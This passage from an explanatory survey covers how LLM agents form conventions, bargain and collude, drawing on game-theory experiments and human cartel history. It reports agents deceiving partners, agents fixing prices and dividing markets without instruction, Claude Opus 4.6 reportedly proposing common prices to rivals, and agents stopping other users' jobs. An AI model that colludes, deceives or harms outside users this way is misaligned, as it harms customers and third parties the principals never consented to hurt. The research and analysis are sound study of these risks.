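Suppose A can send B a message before they book the weekly call. If A writes "I will book the morning", A is still free to book the afternoon. Game theorists call free, non-binding messages like this cheap talk. But B has good reason to believe it, because if B books the morning too, A would only lose by booking the afternoon. The economist Gary Charness describes a one-way message in the Battle of the Sexes as self-signalling, because the sender wants to send it only if it is true.

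A single message from one side therefore breaks the symmetry between identical agents and lets them coordinate. It also favors the sender, since A gets 10 and B gets 7. If A always writes first, B defers every time and always gets the smaller payoff.

When both agents can send messages, each can insist on its own preference. In 1987 the economist Joseph Farrell analysed players who announce their choices at the same time. If the announcements match, the players carry them out. If not, they play as if nobody had spoken. The table applies this reasoning to the weekly call. If there are several rounds, the agents announce again after each clash.

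| Rounds of announcements | Chance that an agent insists at first | Calls matched | Points for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 48% | 4.12 |
| One | 67% | 71% | 6.05 |
| Two | 81% | 80% | 6.82 |
| Three | 95% | 82% | 6.99 |

Talking helps, but agents have less reason to give way now if they can do so later. However many rounds they talk for, each can expect less than 7 points, which is what an agent would get by deferring at once to a partner that insists.

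This limit applies to agents that can only name an hour for a single call. If agents can also propose a rule, one could suggest "mornings this week, afternoons next", which is worth 8.5 points a week to each agent. They would then have only the order of turns to argue about, which matters little to patient agents.

Experiments with people fit the table fairly well. In *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) had people play the game once after announcing their intended choices. Players coordinated best when only one of them could send a message. Two-way messages led to more conflict, though three rounds of messages worked better than one. The language models in *DPBench* also needed more than one round of messages to avoid deadlock.

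An assistant may not know how much its partner's principal minds giving way. In *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025) studied people playing a Battle of the Sexes game in which each side had private information. About 80 per cent of their messages about that information were truthful, and payoffs were again higher when only one player could speak.

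### Language models that exchange messages

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, who developed *FAIRGAME*, later added messages to its Battle of the Sexes game, which has the same payoffs as the weekly call (*Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, 2025). They tested GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick in English, Arabic and Vietnamese. Each agent sent one message before each choice. As in the earlier experiments, each agent was prompted to be cooperative or selfish.

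Messages lowered coordination overall. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o pairs went from almost never matching to matching moderately often without messages, but improved only slightly with them. Llama pairs improved a little without messages and got slightly worse with them. In Vietnamese, Llama pairs earned as much or more with messages, while in English and Arabic they often did slightly better without them, especially in one-round games. These scores are very uncertain, so the differences between languages may not be reliable.

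The researchers measured message length and counted common words but did not classify the proposals, so it is unclear whether any agents proposed taking turns. English messages in the ten-round games averaged between 500 and 685 characters, which is long enough to suggest a schedule. Common words included "preference", "time" and "appreciate", which could come from an offer to alternate or from a polite refusal to give way. Each agent sent only one message per round, so the agents had little chance to resolve a disagreement before choosing.

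Messages can make agents alternate less without making them worse off. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested four small models in ten-round games, including Snowdrift, where each player would rather leave a job to the other. Each player got 3 if they shared the job and 0 if neither did it. If only one did it, that player got 1 and the other got 5.

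Without messages, both players switched their choice every round in 583 of 600 pairs of Qwen 2.5 agents and 526 of 599 pairs of Granite 3.3 agents. In 88 per cent of those Qwen pairs and 80 per cent of those Granite pairs, the players switched in step, both doing the job in one round and both leaving it undone in the next. They averaged 1.5 points instead of the 3 they would have earned by taking turns. When each agent could send a one-sentence message before choosing, the players switched much less often and shared the job more often. Sharing the job every round earns the same score as taking turns, so messages moved the agents towards a different fair arrangement.

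Agents can also use messages to repair a convention after a mistake. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, had copies of Gemma 3 12B play 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The program reversed one intended move in ten at random, so agents could not tell an accidental defection from a deliberate one. After both had defected, agents with neutral instructions returned to cooperation 22 per cent of the time with messages and 9 per cent without. An assistant that accidentally booked the wrong hour could explain that it still meant to keep to the schedule.

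Agents told to deceive broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate. Breaking a promise doesn't help in the Battle of the Sexes, where an agent that announces the morning and then books the afternoon gets nothing. But an agent could gain by falsely claiming that its principal is never free in the afternoon.

### How contracts and mediators work

Some arrangements let agents bind themselves. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these with repeated play in four social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by defecting although everyone would be better off if all cooperated. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma; the Public Goods game, in which three players decide whether to contribute to a common pool; the Trust Game, in which one player decides whether to invest more with another, who decides whether to share the returns; and the Traveler's Dilemma,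 in which two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other.

A mediator in these experiments is a published plan that chooses moves for the agents that delegate to it, and a contract is a set of payments between players that depend on what they do. Unlike the learned mediators described earlier, these were written by the agents themselves, in four steps:

1. Each agent proposes a mediator or a contract.
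2. The agents vote for all the proposals they approve of. The one with the most votes wins, and chance breaks a tie.
3. Each agent decides whether to delegate its move to the winning mediator, or whether to accept the winning contract.
4. They play one round. The mediator moves for the agents that delegated, or the contract's payments adjust the points.

In the *CoopEval* version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose a mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects for a player who delegates alone. If player B delegates, player A gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by not delegating. A contract could instead require a lone defector to transfer 2 points to the other player. Cooperating would then earn 2 and defecting would earn 1, whatever the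 other player did.

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. They paired every model with every other and told each to maximise its own points. The scores below are averages across all four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated users gradually switching to the models that earned the most.

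| Arrangement | Average score | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| New partners, with their recent record | 0.321 | not calculated |
| New partners, with a fuller record | 0.227 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contract | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Contracts had the highest average, but the models did not always share the gains evenly. In the Public Goods game, a player gets 1 if everyone defects and 1.5 if everyone cooperates. Under contracts the models averaged 1.44, with Claude at 0.85 and Qwen at 1.78. Claude's figure is very uncertain because it varied widely between the three repetitions. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. A contract can evidently bring a group close to its best total while leaving the member that agreed to pay worse off than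 with no contract.

When the models explained their choices, they mostly mentioned their own points and what a rational partner would do. They almost never mentioned equality or social norms, although the instruction to maximise their own points may have discouraged such reasons.

### Why changing partners undermined cooperation

An agent that cooperates with a fixed partner can expect that partner to cooperate in return. When agents met a new partner every round, cooperation fell sharply, even though they could see what the new partner had done in its last three rounds.

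The models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. When the partner had just defected, the models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time. Uncertainty about the other player's intentions was a stated reason for 58 per cent of their choices.

Retaliation can spread in such a group. If B defects to punish C for an earlier defection, A may see only that B defected, and punish B. In theory, a fuller record prevents this by showing that B was responding to C's defection. But the models scored lower when the record included their partners' earlier partners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they scored higher when records were shorter, so they may have had trouble using long ones.

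Turn-taking among changing partners faces a similar difficulty. If B gave way to C yesterday and is dealing with A today, B may expect to get its favourite hour, but A gained nothing from that concession. Before giving way, A would need to see B's record and accept that a favour to someone else counts.

### From social dilemmas to the weekly call

The *CoopEval* scores are a poor guide to which arrangement would work best for the weekly call. Tewolde and colleagues left out cheap talk, shared signals such as a coin toss, and letting one player commit first, because none of them removes the incentive to defect in a social dilemma. The Battle of the Sexes has no such incentive, so all three can work there without further enforcement.

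Even a small change of game altered the ranking. As a check, the researchers ran the Stag Hunt, in which two players do best by both choosing a risky option but may settle for a safer one. Out of 5 points, the models averaged 3.67 with no arrangement, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediators and 4.79 with repetition. With changing partners, which had worked badly in the dilemmas, they averaged 4.89 or 4.96. Contracts probably helped least because GPT-4o and Qwen had difficulty using them. The Stag Hunt is closer to the weekly call than the dilemmas are, but its players agree on which outcome is best.

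*CoopEval* also proves that these arrangements can sustain any outcome that every player prefers to some Nash equilibrium of the original game. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is one such outcome. For arrangements that rely on repetition, the proof assumes that play is likely enough to continue. In the weekly call, both agents do better with either the morning or the afternoon than by randomising separately, so the proof covers both times but gives no reason to choose between them.

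A contract could remove the conflict of preference by having whichever agent gets its favourite hour pay the other 1.5 points. Every match would then be worth 8.5 points to each agent. They would still have to choose the same hour, so the contract would need to name one. The principals would also have to be willing to pay and measure their gains in the same currency. A mediator, such as a booking service, could pick mornings in odd weeks and afternoons in even ones.

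The agents might disagree about which proposal to adopt. For example, A could propose a mediator that always books the morning, and B one that always books the afternoon. If each voted only for its own proposal in the *CoopEval* procedure, chance would break the tie, so the vote would work like a shared fair coin. Tewolde and colleagues note that without the vote, agents faced with several similar proposals would have a severe coordination problem.

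### Measuring a fair bargain

Bargaining studies usually have agents divide several items, which each agent may value differently. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (2025), Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues had agents negotiate over a set of items and judged the results by welfare, envy-freeness and regret.

Suppose A and B are dividing a meeting room, a projector and a parking space. A values them at 6, 3 and 1, and B at 4, 3 and 3. The table compares two possible deals.

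| Deal | A's value | B's value | Welfare | Would either prefer the other's share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gets the room, B the rest | 6 | 6 | 12 | no |
| A gets the room and projector, B the parking space | 9 | 3 | 12 | yes, B would |

Welfare is the sum of the two values, and it is the same in both deals. Only the first deal is envy-free, meaning that neither side would rather have the other's share. The second is not, because B values A's share at 7 and its own at 3. Regret is the number of points a user loses by choosing one model as negotiator instead of another. If the user's model wins 6 points against a given set of opponents and another model would have won 7, the user's regret is 1.

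Smithline and colleagues compared nine versions of language models with a reinforcement-learning agent and some simple rule-based ones. They treated the choice of negotiator as a game and looked for its equilibria. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the best balance of welfare and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Similarly, in the repeated games, GPT-4 with social chain-of-thought gave way to a partner that never changed its choice. All these models are now old, so their ranking matters less than the advantage inflexible partners had in both cases.

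*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026) covers more than 30 models and over 5,000 negotiations about dividing items, agreeing on treaties and sharing a budget. More capable models increased the joint gains but also took more from weaker partners. Differences in capability mattered less in the treaty negotiations. Giving models more time to reason did not reliably improve their bargains. A stronger agent can therefore benefit whoever it represents at the other side's expense, even as the joint gains rise.

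An equal split can waste value when agents negotiate several issues at once. Suppose A cares twice as much about the hour of a call as about its length, and B the reverse. If they compromise halfway on both, they get three quarters of the joint value they would get if A chose the hour and B chose the length. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) examines whether language models find such trades and whether a fixed procedure helps.

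Standards like Agent2Agent specify how agents from different organisations exchange messages but don't ensure that the resulting deals are fair or efficient. In tests with two models, free conversation led to a deal in about 97 per cent of trials for one model and 93 per cent for the other. When the agents had to follow a set procedure for making offers, both models always reached a deal. A program that checked each message before delivering it also made the results less variable. When three agents had to find a fair allocation, however, only 4.2 per cent of trials succeeded, too few to draw conclusions about fairness.

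Albayaydh and Zhao also tested a sealed auction in which an agent does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to it. The winner pays an amount set by the others' bids, so overstating its own value cannot lower the price. Such a rule could discourage principals from exaggerating how much they want a morning slot, if they were willing to pay for it. Both models allocated the item efficiently in every trial. One always bid its true value. The other usually bid close to its true value but matched it in only 3.3 per cent of trials, so the rule does not guarantee honest bids.

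Agents may also be too quick to agree. In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), players of a conquest game made private, non-binding deals while pursuing secret goals. Language-model agents accepted offers without a counteroffer 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 56.3 per cent for people. They also kept their deals more reliably than people, which would help a turn-taking agreement last.

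### Agents bargaining for real people

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then negotiated without consulting them again. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in the market whose deals people carried out, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

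Anthropic also ran three simulated markets with the same participants. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Across all four markets, sellers represented by Opus got an estimated $2.68 more for the same item, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12.

The participants did not seem to notice, giving Opus deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in three. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once the sellers' higher asking prices were taken into account.

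In one sale, two agents followed the human convention of splitting the difference. The seller's agent asked $75 for a folding bicycle, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they agreed on $65. This rule is easy to propose because both sides can see the midpoint, but it favours whoever opens with the more extreme offer. In another market, Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

### When a bargain becomes a rule

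Most of these negotiations were single bargains, which the agents had no reason to treat as precedents. Even after a long exchange about this week's call, A and B could still disagree about what precedent the deal set. To agree on a convention, they would also have to settle what happens in later weeks. An experiment could test whether they had done so by bringing the same agents back, giving them a record of the first deal and not letting them talk.

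*CalBench* comes closer, because the same five agents schedule several meetings one after another. An agent that moved an errand for the first meeting could ask the others to make room for the second. The burdens were unequal at the end, which suggests that the agents did not do this consistently. However, the series was short and the participants changed between meetings, so the agents had few chances to return a favour.

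A lasting rule could matter most to a principal with a weaker agent. If two agents negotiate the hour again every week, the better negotiator can gain a little each time, and *Project Deal* suggests that the weaker agent's principal may not notice. If they agree to alternate, negotiating skill matters only once, when they choose the rule and who goes first, so the stronger agent has a reason to keep negotiating week by week.

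## Effects on people outside the convention

When suppliers take turns winning a buyer's contracts, their convention can score perfectly for efficiency and fairness while the buyer pays for it.

### Bid rotation

Suppose a buyer needs a similar job done every month and gives it to the lowest of three sealed bids. Firms A, B and C can each do the job at a cost of 60. If they compete, the winning bid will be close to 60. Instead they agree to take turns winning, in the order A, B, C. Each month the firm whose turn it is bids 90 and the other two bid 95. After three months each firm has made a profit of 30, and the buyer has paid 270 instead of about 180. The order of wins fits Perfect Alternation, so it would get a CALT score of 1.

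The US Department of Justice uses the term "bid rotation" for a scheme in which all the conspirators submit bids but take turns being the lowest bidder. The losing bids help hide the scheme by making it look as if the firms competed.

Unlike the weekly call, bid rotation needs a threat to sustain it. A firm that has just had its turn could bid 89 the next month and make a profit of 29 immediately, instead of waiting two more months for its next turn. If undercutting would end the rotation and leave all three firms with no profit from then on, waiting is better only when the discount factor is above about 0.75. By the same reasoning, the threshold is about 0.62 for two firms, 0.86 for five and 0.93 for ten, so rotation is harder to sustain with more bidders.

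Between November 1958 and October 1959, General Electric, Westinghouse and three other makers of electrical equipment met 25 times to fix prices, according to the Ohio Attorney General's *The Legal Side of the Moon* (2017). The firms took turns bidding low, and the phase of the moon on the day of the bid determined whose turn it was. Time's *The Great Conspiracy* describes executives working out such arrangements at conventions and in hotels and private homes.

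The moon served as a shared signal, like the coin in Aumann's correlated equilibrium, and it also disguised the pattern. A plain rotation is easy to spot because it rarely happens by chance. If three firms were equally likely to win each contract, nine contracts in a row would follow a strict rotation only about once in 3,300 times. The scheme lasted an estimated seven years and covered bids worth over $175 million a year. It was discovered when the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, noticed that supposedly secret bids were identical. The fines came to almost $2 million, less than 0.2 per cent of the value of the rigged bids.

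These executives had to meet to set up their scheme, but in theory bidders can rotate without talking. Andreas Blume and Paul Heidhues, in *Modeling tacit collusion in auctions*, study bidders who see only who won each past auction. At the start nothing distinguishes the bidders, so no strategy can pick out one of them to go next. Winning gives a bidder a "name", and the others can then treat it differently. The first match distinguishes the players in the same way in Lau and Mui's strategy for the Battle of the Sexes. Blume and Heidhues show that collusion is impossible if bidders never use these names. If they do use them, the lack of communication still limits what impatient bidders can achieve, but sufficiently patient ones can overcome this.

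Strict rotation also costs the cartel money, because the contract goes to whichever firm is next even when another could do the job more cheaply that month. *Endogenous bid rotation in repeated auctions* (2013) constructs a scheme for two bidders that earns them more than strict rotation does, without messages, side payments or a shared random signal. A buyer who looks only for a regular order of winners could therefore miss the more profitable schemes.

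### Taking turns at a discount

Sellers may also take turns cutting prices. Rajiv Lal's 1990 paper *Price Promotions* models two national brands and a local competitor. Each national brand has loyal customers who will pay its regular price, while other shoppers buy whatever is cheapest. If neither national brand offers a discount, the local one attracts those other shoppers. If both offer one, they earn less from their loyal customers and split the other shoppers between them.

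Lal shows that if enough shoppers switch brands and the firms are patient enough, the two national brands can alternate promotions, with one on sale while the other charges its regular price. He describes this as implicit collusion, though a shopper who sees a sale every week could easily mistake it for competition.

Kang turned Lal's model into one of the repeated games for Qwen 3.5-27B. In each round, two copies of the model, each playing a brand, chose between a regular price, a promotion and a very low price that served as punishment. When one promoted and the other did not, the promoter got 4 points and the other lost 1. When both promoted, both got 0. Taking turns promoting averaged 1.5 points a round for each, but the brand due to charge its regular price could avoid losing a point by promoting too.

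A brand that cheated faced two rounds of price war at −2 points each, after which the turns resumed. Late in the game, when the chance of continuing was 0.75, a brand that accepted its bad turn could expect about 4.6 points in total, against 0.5 if it cheated. The table shows how often both copies kept taking turns in the late rounds.

| Procedure | Payoffs known | Payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|
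| Direct choice | 0% | 0% |
| SCoT | 0% | 3.6% |
| Sampling a hypothesis and planning | 100% | 75.9% |

The agents got this arrangement from the prompt, which described the alternating pattern and its punishment rule and told each copy to expect the other to follow them. Only the copies that planned ahead followed the pattern and the rule. With known payoffs, the other two procedures scored 100 per cent on a looser measure that also counted rounds in which both brands promoted, so they probably promoted in every round. Customers would have preferred that, so the procedure that was best at keeping to the convention was probably the worst for them, although they do not appear in the payoffs.

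### Fairness between producers

In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Each firm gains by producing more but lowers the price for the others. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents running on Gemini Pro play such a game. In one version with two agents, the payoffs were those of sellers who had no costs and faced a price of 15 minus total output.

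| | Output of each | Price | Profit of each | Gain to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 5 | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| Where the agents settled | 3.75 | 7.5 | about 28.1 | about 28.1 |

The gain to customers is the most they would have paid minus what they did pay. Together the two sellers gained about 6 points, while their customers lost about 22. Yao and colleagues call the lower output the social optimum, but they add up only the agents' payoffs.

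The agents reached this result step by step. Both started with an output of 5, then one cut its output to 4 and the other followed. By the fifth round, both were producing 3.75. In their written reasoning, the agents often appealed to fairness and tended to assume that their rival valued the outcome as they did. Yao and colleagues conclude that fairness is central to how the models cooperate.

But strategy probably explains part of the cooperation. Near the end of the game, one agent began producing more, and in the last round it chose the output that earned it the most. Agents also stopped cooperating when their valuations were far apart. The prompt may have encouraged cooperation too. In a companion game about sharing network capacity, Yao and colleagues told the agents that lower bids would benefit everyone and advised them to signal cooperation and punish a rival that exploited them.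 It is unclear from the paper whether the agents in the Cournot game received similar advice.

### Dividing markets without being told to

Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) gave their agents less help in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*. Two firms, each run by a copy of the same model, decided how much of two products to make. In the main version, one firm could make product A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and the other firm's costs were the reverse. The agents could not communicate and were prompted to maximise long-run profit.

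In a run with GPT-4.1 that Lin and colleagues present as representative, each firm ended up as the only seller of one product. If the firms competed as the Nash equilibrium predicts, both products would sell for about 63, but a product's only seller does best by charging 70. If the firms split the products completely and charge that price, each earns 1,800 a round instead of about 1,440, and customers lose about 890 in total. In the run, customers gained 73 per cent of what they would have gained at the Nash equilibrium. A complete split from the start would have lowered that to 67 per cent.

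Some of this division of labour is efficient, because each firm took over the product it could make more cheaply. But firms also divided the market when their costs differed by only 1 per unit, so the difference may have served more as a cue for which firm should take which product. The prompt also included a statement that making little or none of a product might sometimes be more profitable. This suggested half of the solution, although the prompt did not mention cooperating with the other firm.

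### Raising prices together

The best-known experiment on pricing is *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer. Two GPT-4 agents, told to maximise long-run profit, set prices for 300 rounds. They settled on prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages, and their written plans showed concern about starting a price war. Small changes in the prompt's wording affected how high prices went.

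Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, adapted this design for four sellers and newer models. Each product cost 1 to make. The competitive price was 1.33, and a single owner of all four firms would have charged 2.05. The agents saw everyone's recent prices but did not communicate, and the prompt did not mention rivals' strategies. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four companies, run with little or no reasoning.

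| Sellers | Average price | Sellers' profit (0 = competition, 1 = monopoly) | Customers' gain (1 = competition, 0 = monopoly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

The GPT sellers did not compete, despite their low profits. Their prices drifted so high that too many customers stopped buying, which hurt both sellers and customers. In 4 of 20 runs, the Gemini sellers kept charging 3.00, the price they had all chosen in the first round, and described it as a stable cooperative equilibrium. At this focal point, each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned by competing.

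How a company sets up an agent also affects prices. In Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), *How language model agents reshape price competition*, some agents chose one price every round after seeing the raw record of recent rounds, including the rival's prices. Pairs of these agents kept prices high even when their products were identical, a case in which standard learning programs usually end up pricing close to cost. Other agents received a summary of their own results and set the odds of charging various prices for a block of rounds at a time. When these agents played each other, prices moved towards the competitive level.

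Agents collude more easily when they can message one another. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), where both sellers and buyers submit offers, sellers colluded significantly more when they could communicate with each other. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts a report by the company Andon Labs that Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending business, proposed common prices to its rivals and later wrote that "my pricing coordination worked."

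The experiments differ a great deal in how much the prompt suggested.

| Experiment | What the prompt offered besides a goal | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Kang | The pattern, its punishment rule and an expectation that the partner would follow them | Took turns offering promotions |
| Yao and colleagues | Advice to cooperate, at least in the companion game | Cut output |
| Lin and colleagues | A remark that making none of a product might pay | Divided the products |
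| Lee | Nothing about rivals' strategies | Often kept prices high |

Only Kang's agents took turns, and their prompt told them how. The conventions that emerged without prompting were simpler, such as charging similar prices or staying out of each other's market. No experiment seems to have tested whether language models would start rotating bids without being told to.

### How far laboratory markets resemble real ones

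These markets have few sellers, no new firm can enter when prices rise, and nobody investigates or fines the sellers. Real markets could be much less favourable to collusion.

Keppo, Li and colleagues tested some of these differences with DeepSeek-R1 agents in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026). Two patient sellers kept prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. The figure rose to 36 per cent with three sellers, then fell to 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. With two sellers, it was 10 per cent when one cared only about immediate profit and 7 per cent when one had less market data than the other. But pairing a larger model with a smaller one hardly reduced prices, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead.

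Having more sellers does not reliably keep prices down, though. In Lee's markets of four Claude sellers, prices settled about 44 per cent above the competitive level. Mixing models did not reliably help either. A market with one seller of each model was close to competitive, but two Gemini and two Claude sellers together earned 92 per cent of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, more than either model earned when competing only with copies of itself.

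Some real markets also have only a few sellers. Lee cites research on German petrol stations, where margins in areas with two stations rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had. The software was not a language model, but the customers and prices were real. The effects of new sellers entering the market and of the threat of a fine remain mostly untested. A firm could instruct its agent not to collude, but the evidence that this works is mixed. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini responded to such instructions, while Lee describes another study in which a ban in the prompt made no difference but outside enforcement did.

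### Minorities and latecomers

A convention can also favour one group over another when the groups start out equal. Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Peyton Young modelled this in 2001. In their model, two agents divide 100 points, and each demands 30, 50 or 70. If the demands total 100 or less, each agent gets what it demanded. Otherwise both get nothing. Each agent remembers its recent partners' demands and usually makes the demand that would have earned the most against them.

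Half of the agents now get a blue tag and the other half a green one. The colours don't affect the payoffs, but agents keep a separate memory for each colour. A blue agent might remember ten greens, of whom six demanded 30, two demanded 50 and two demanded 70. Against these partners, demanding 70 would have earned an average of 42, compared with 40 for demanding 50 and 30 for demanding 30, so the blue agent demands 70 from the next green it meets.

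As more blues do the same, greens find that 30 is the only demand that earns them anything from a blue. A convention forms in which greens always defer to blues, although chance could just as easily have favored greens. Blues may still split the points equally with each other, so a blue that looked only at dealings within its own group would see nothing unfair.

A green who arrives after the norm has formed gets nothing by demanding 50 and gets 30 by giving in. A blue who remembers ten greens will lower its demand to 50 only if at least three of them demanded 50. One latecomer therefore cannot change the norm, but a minority of greens could if they kept demanding 50 and accepted getting nothing in some rounds.

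The philosophers Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor have studied how a group's size can put it at a disadvantage. Suppose 10 agents in a population of 100 belong to a minority, and agents meet at random. About 91 per cent of a minority agent's meetings are with majority agents, but only about 10 per cent of a majority agent's meetings are with minority agents. Minority agents therefore learn to deal with the majority much faster than majority agents learn to deal with them.

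Learning faster can hurt or help a minority, depending on the circumstances. If the possible demands are 40, 50 and 60, and everyone begins by choosing among them at random, a demand of 40 earns the most on average. Minority agents soon learn to demand 40, and majority agents, who learn more slowly, then find that they can demand 60 from them. In other circumstances, the faster group can learn to make the high demand first, which is why Bruner's paper is titled *Minority (Dis)advantage in Population Games*.

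Nobody seems to have run these models with language models as the agents. In Köster and colleagues' berry-planting game, the smaller groups gave way to the largest, but those agents learned by reinforcement and had different tastes from the start. Language models in the naming game tend to repeat what worked with recent partners, which resembles the learning assumed in the original models. A small firm's assistant might likewise deal with a large platform's agents every day, while those agents rarely deal with the firm. The comparison holds only if both sides remember past dealings and can tell which group a partner belongs to. An assistant that starts every task with an empty memory would not develop such a norm, though its developer could build one in.

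### The people behind the agents

In Yao and colleagues' game, the first agent to cut its output earned 24 points in that round instead of 25, while its rival's profit rose from 25 to 30. The rival then cut its output too, so the first agent soon gained from its concession. If the rival had not done so, the first agent's principal would have continued to bear the loss.

Lee found a case in which this cost lasted. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini's prices settled at an average of 1.85 and DeepSeek's at 1.79. The slightly lower price attracted enough customers to give the DeepSeek firms 87 per cent of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, against 59 per cent for the Gemini firms. Once prices had settled, Gemini sellers cut their own price only 22 per cent of the time right after a rival undercut them. Across the mixed pairs, Gemini was the model that raised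 prices, but it earned the least of the three models that could keep them both high and stable.

The owner of a Gemini seller still earned more than they would have under competition, but might look at the results and switch to DeepSeek. If both Gemini owners switched, all four firms would be running DeepSeek, and sellers in that market got only 24 per cent of the extra profit. Each owner would rather have someone else's agent keep the price up, much as each player in Snowdrift would rather have the other do the job.

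Equal turns for agents may not benefit people equally. Suppose two agents alternate in booking a meeting room, one for a single consultant and the other for a team of nine. Out of 18 slots, the consultant gets nine and each team member gets one. The agents have taken turns perfectly, and their CALT score would be 1.

A rotation by agent also favors whoever runs the most agents. If one company controls three of the four agents waiting for a machine, it gets three turns in every four. Adding agents would increase its share and reduce that of a person who has only one. A booking system could rotate among principals instead, but it would need a record of which agents work for whom and a rule for whether a team counts as one principal or several.

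Some agents also harm people without having any convention with those people's agents. In *Worse Together*, for example, agents stopped other users' jobs to make room. Unlike a cartel's customers, these users had agents of their own, but that did not always protect them.

### Parallel conduct and competition law

Collusion is generally illegal under competition law only if there is an agreement, as Lee notes. Petrol station owners who watch each other's signs and match prices are usually within the law, while owners who phone each other to fix the price are not. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" for their agents' high prices because of its legal meaning.

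The electrical manufacturers had made an agreement, since their executives met to arrange it. In the United States, a firm convicted of rigging bids may have to repay the overcharges, and the victims can sue for up to three times their losses, according to the Department of Justice. If three pricing agents learned to rotate bids by watching who had won before, the buyer would lose just as much, but there might be no agreement for a prosecutor to prove. An agent that proposes common prices in a message, as Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly did, leaves evidence much closer to a human cartel's, although no person may have intended the collusion.

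Regulators can also act on the conditions that make collusion easier. Keppo and colleagues point to the Justice Department's case against RealPage, a company that sells rent-setting software. The case targeted the sharing of information between competitors. Looking for a culprit among the agents may work less well. Lee warns that the firm that led prices up probably gained the least from the increase, and that the firm that gained the most may only have followed its lead.
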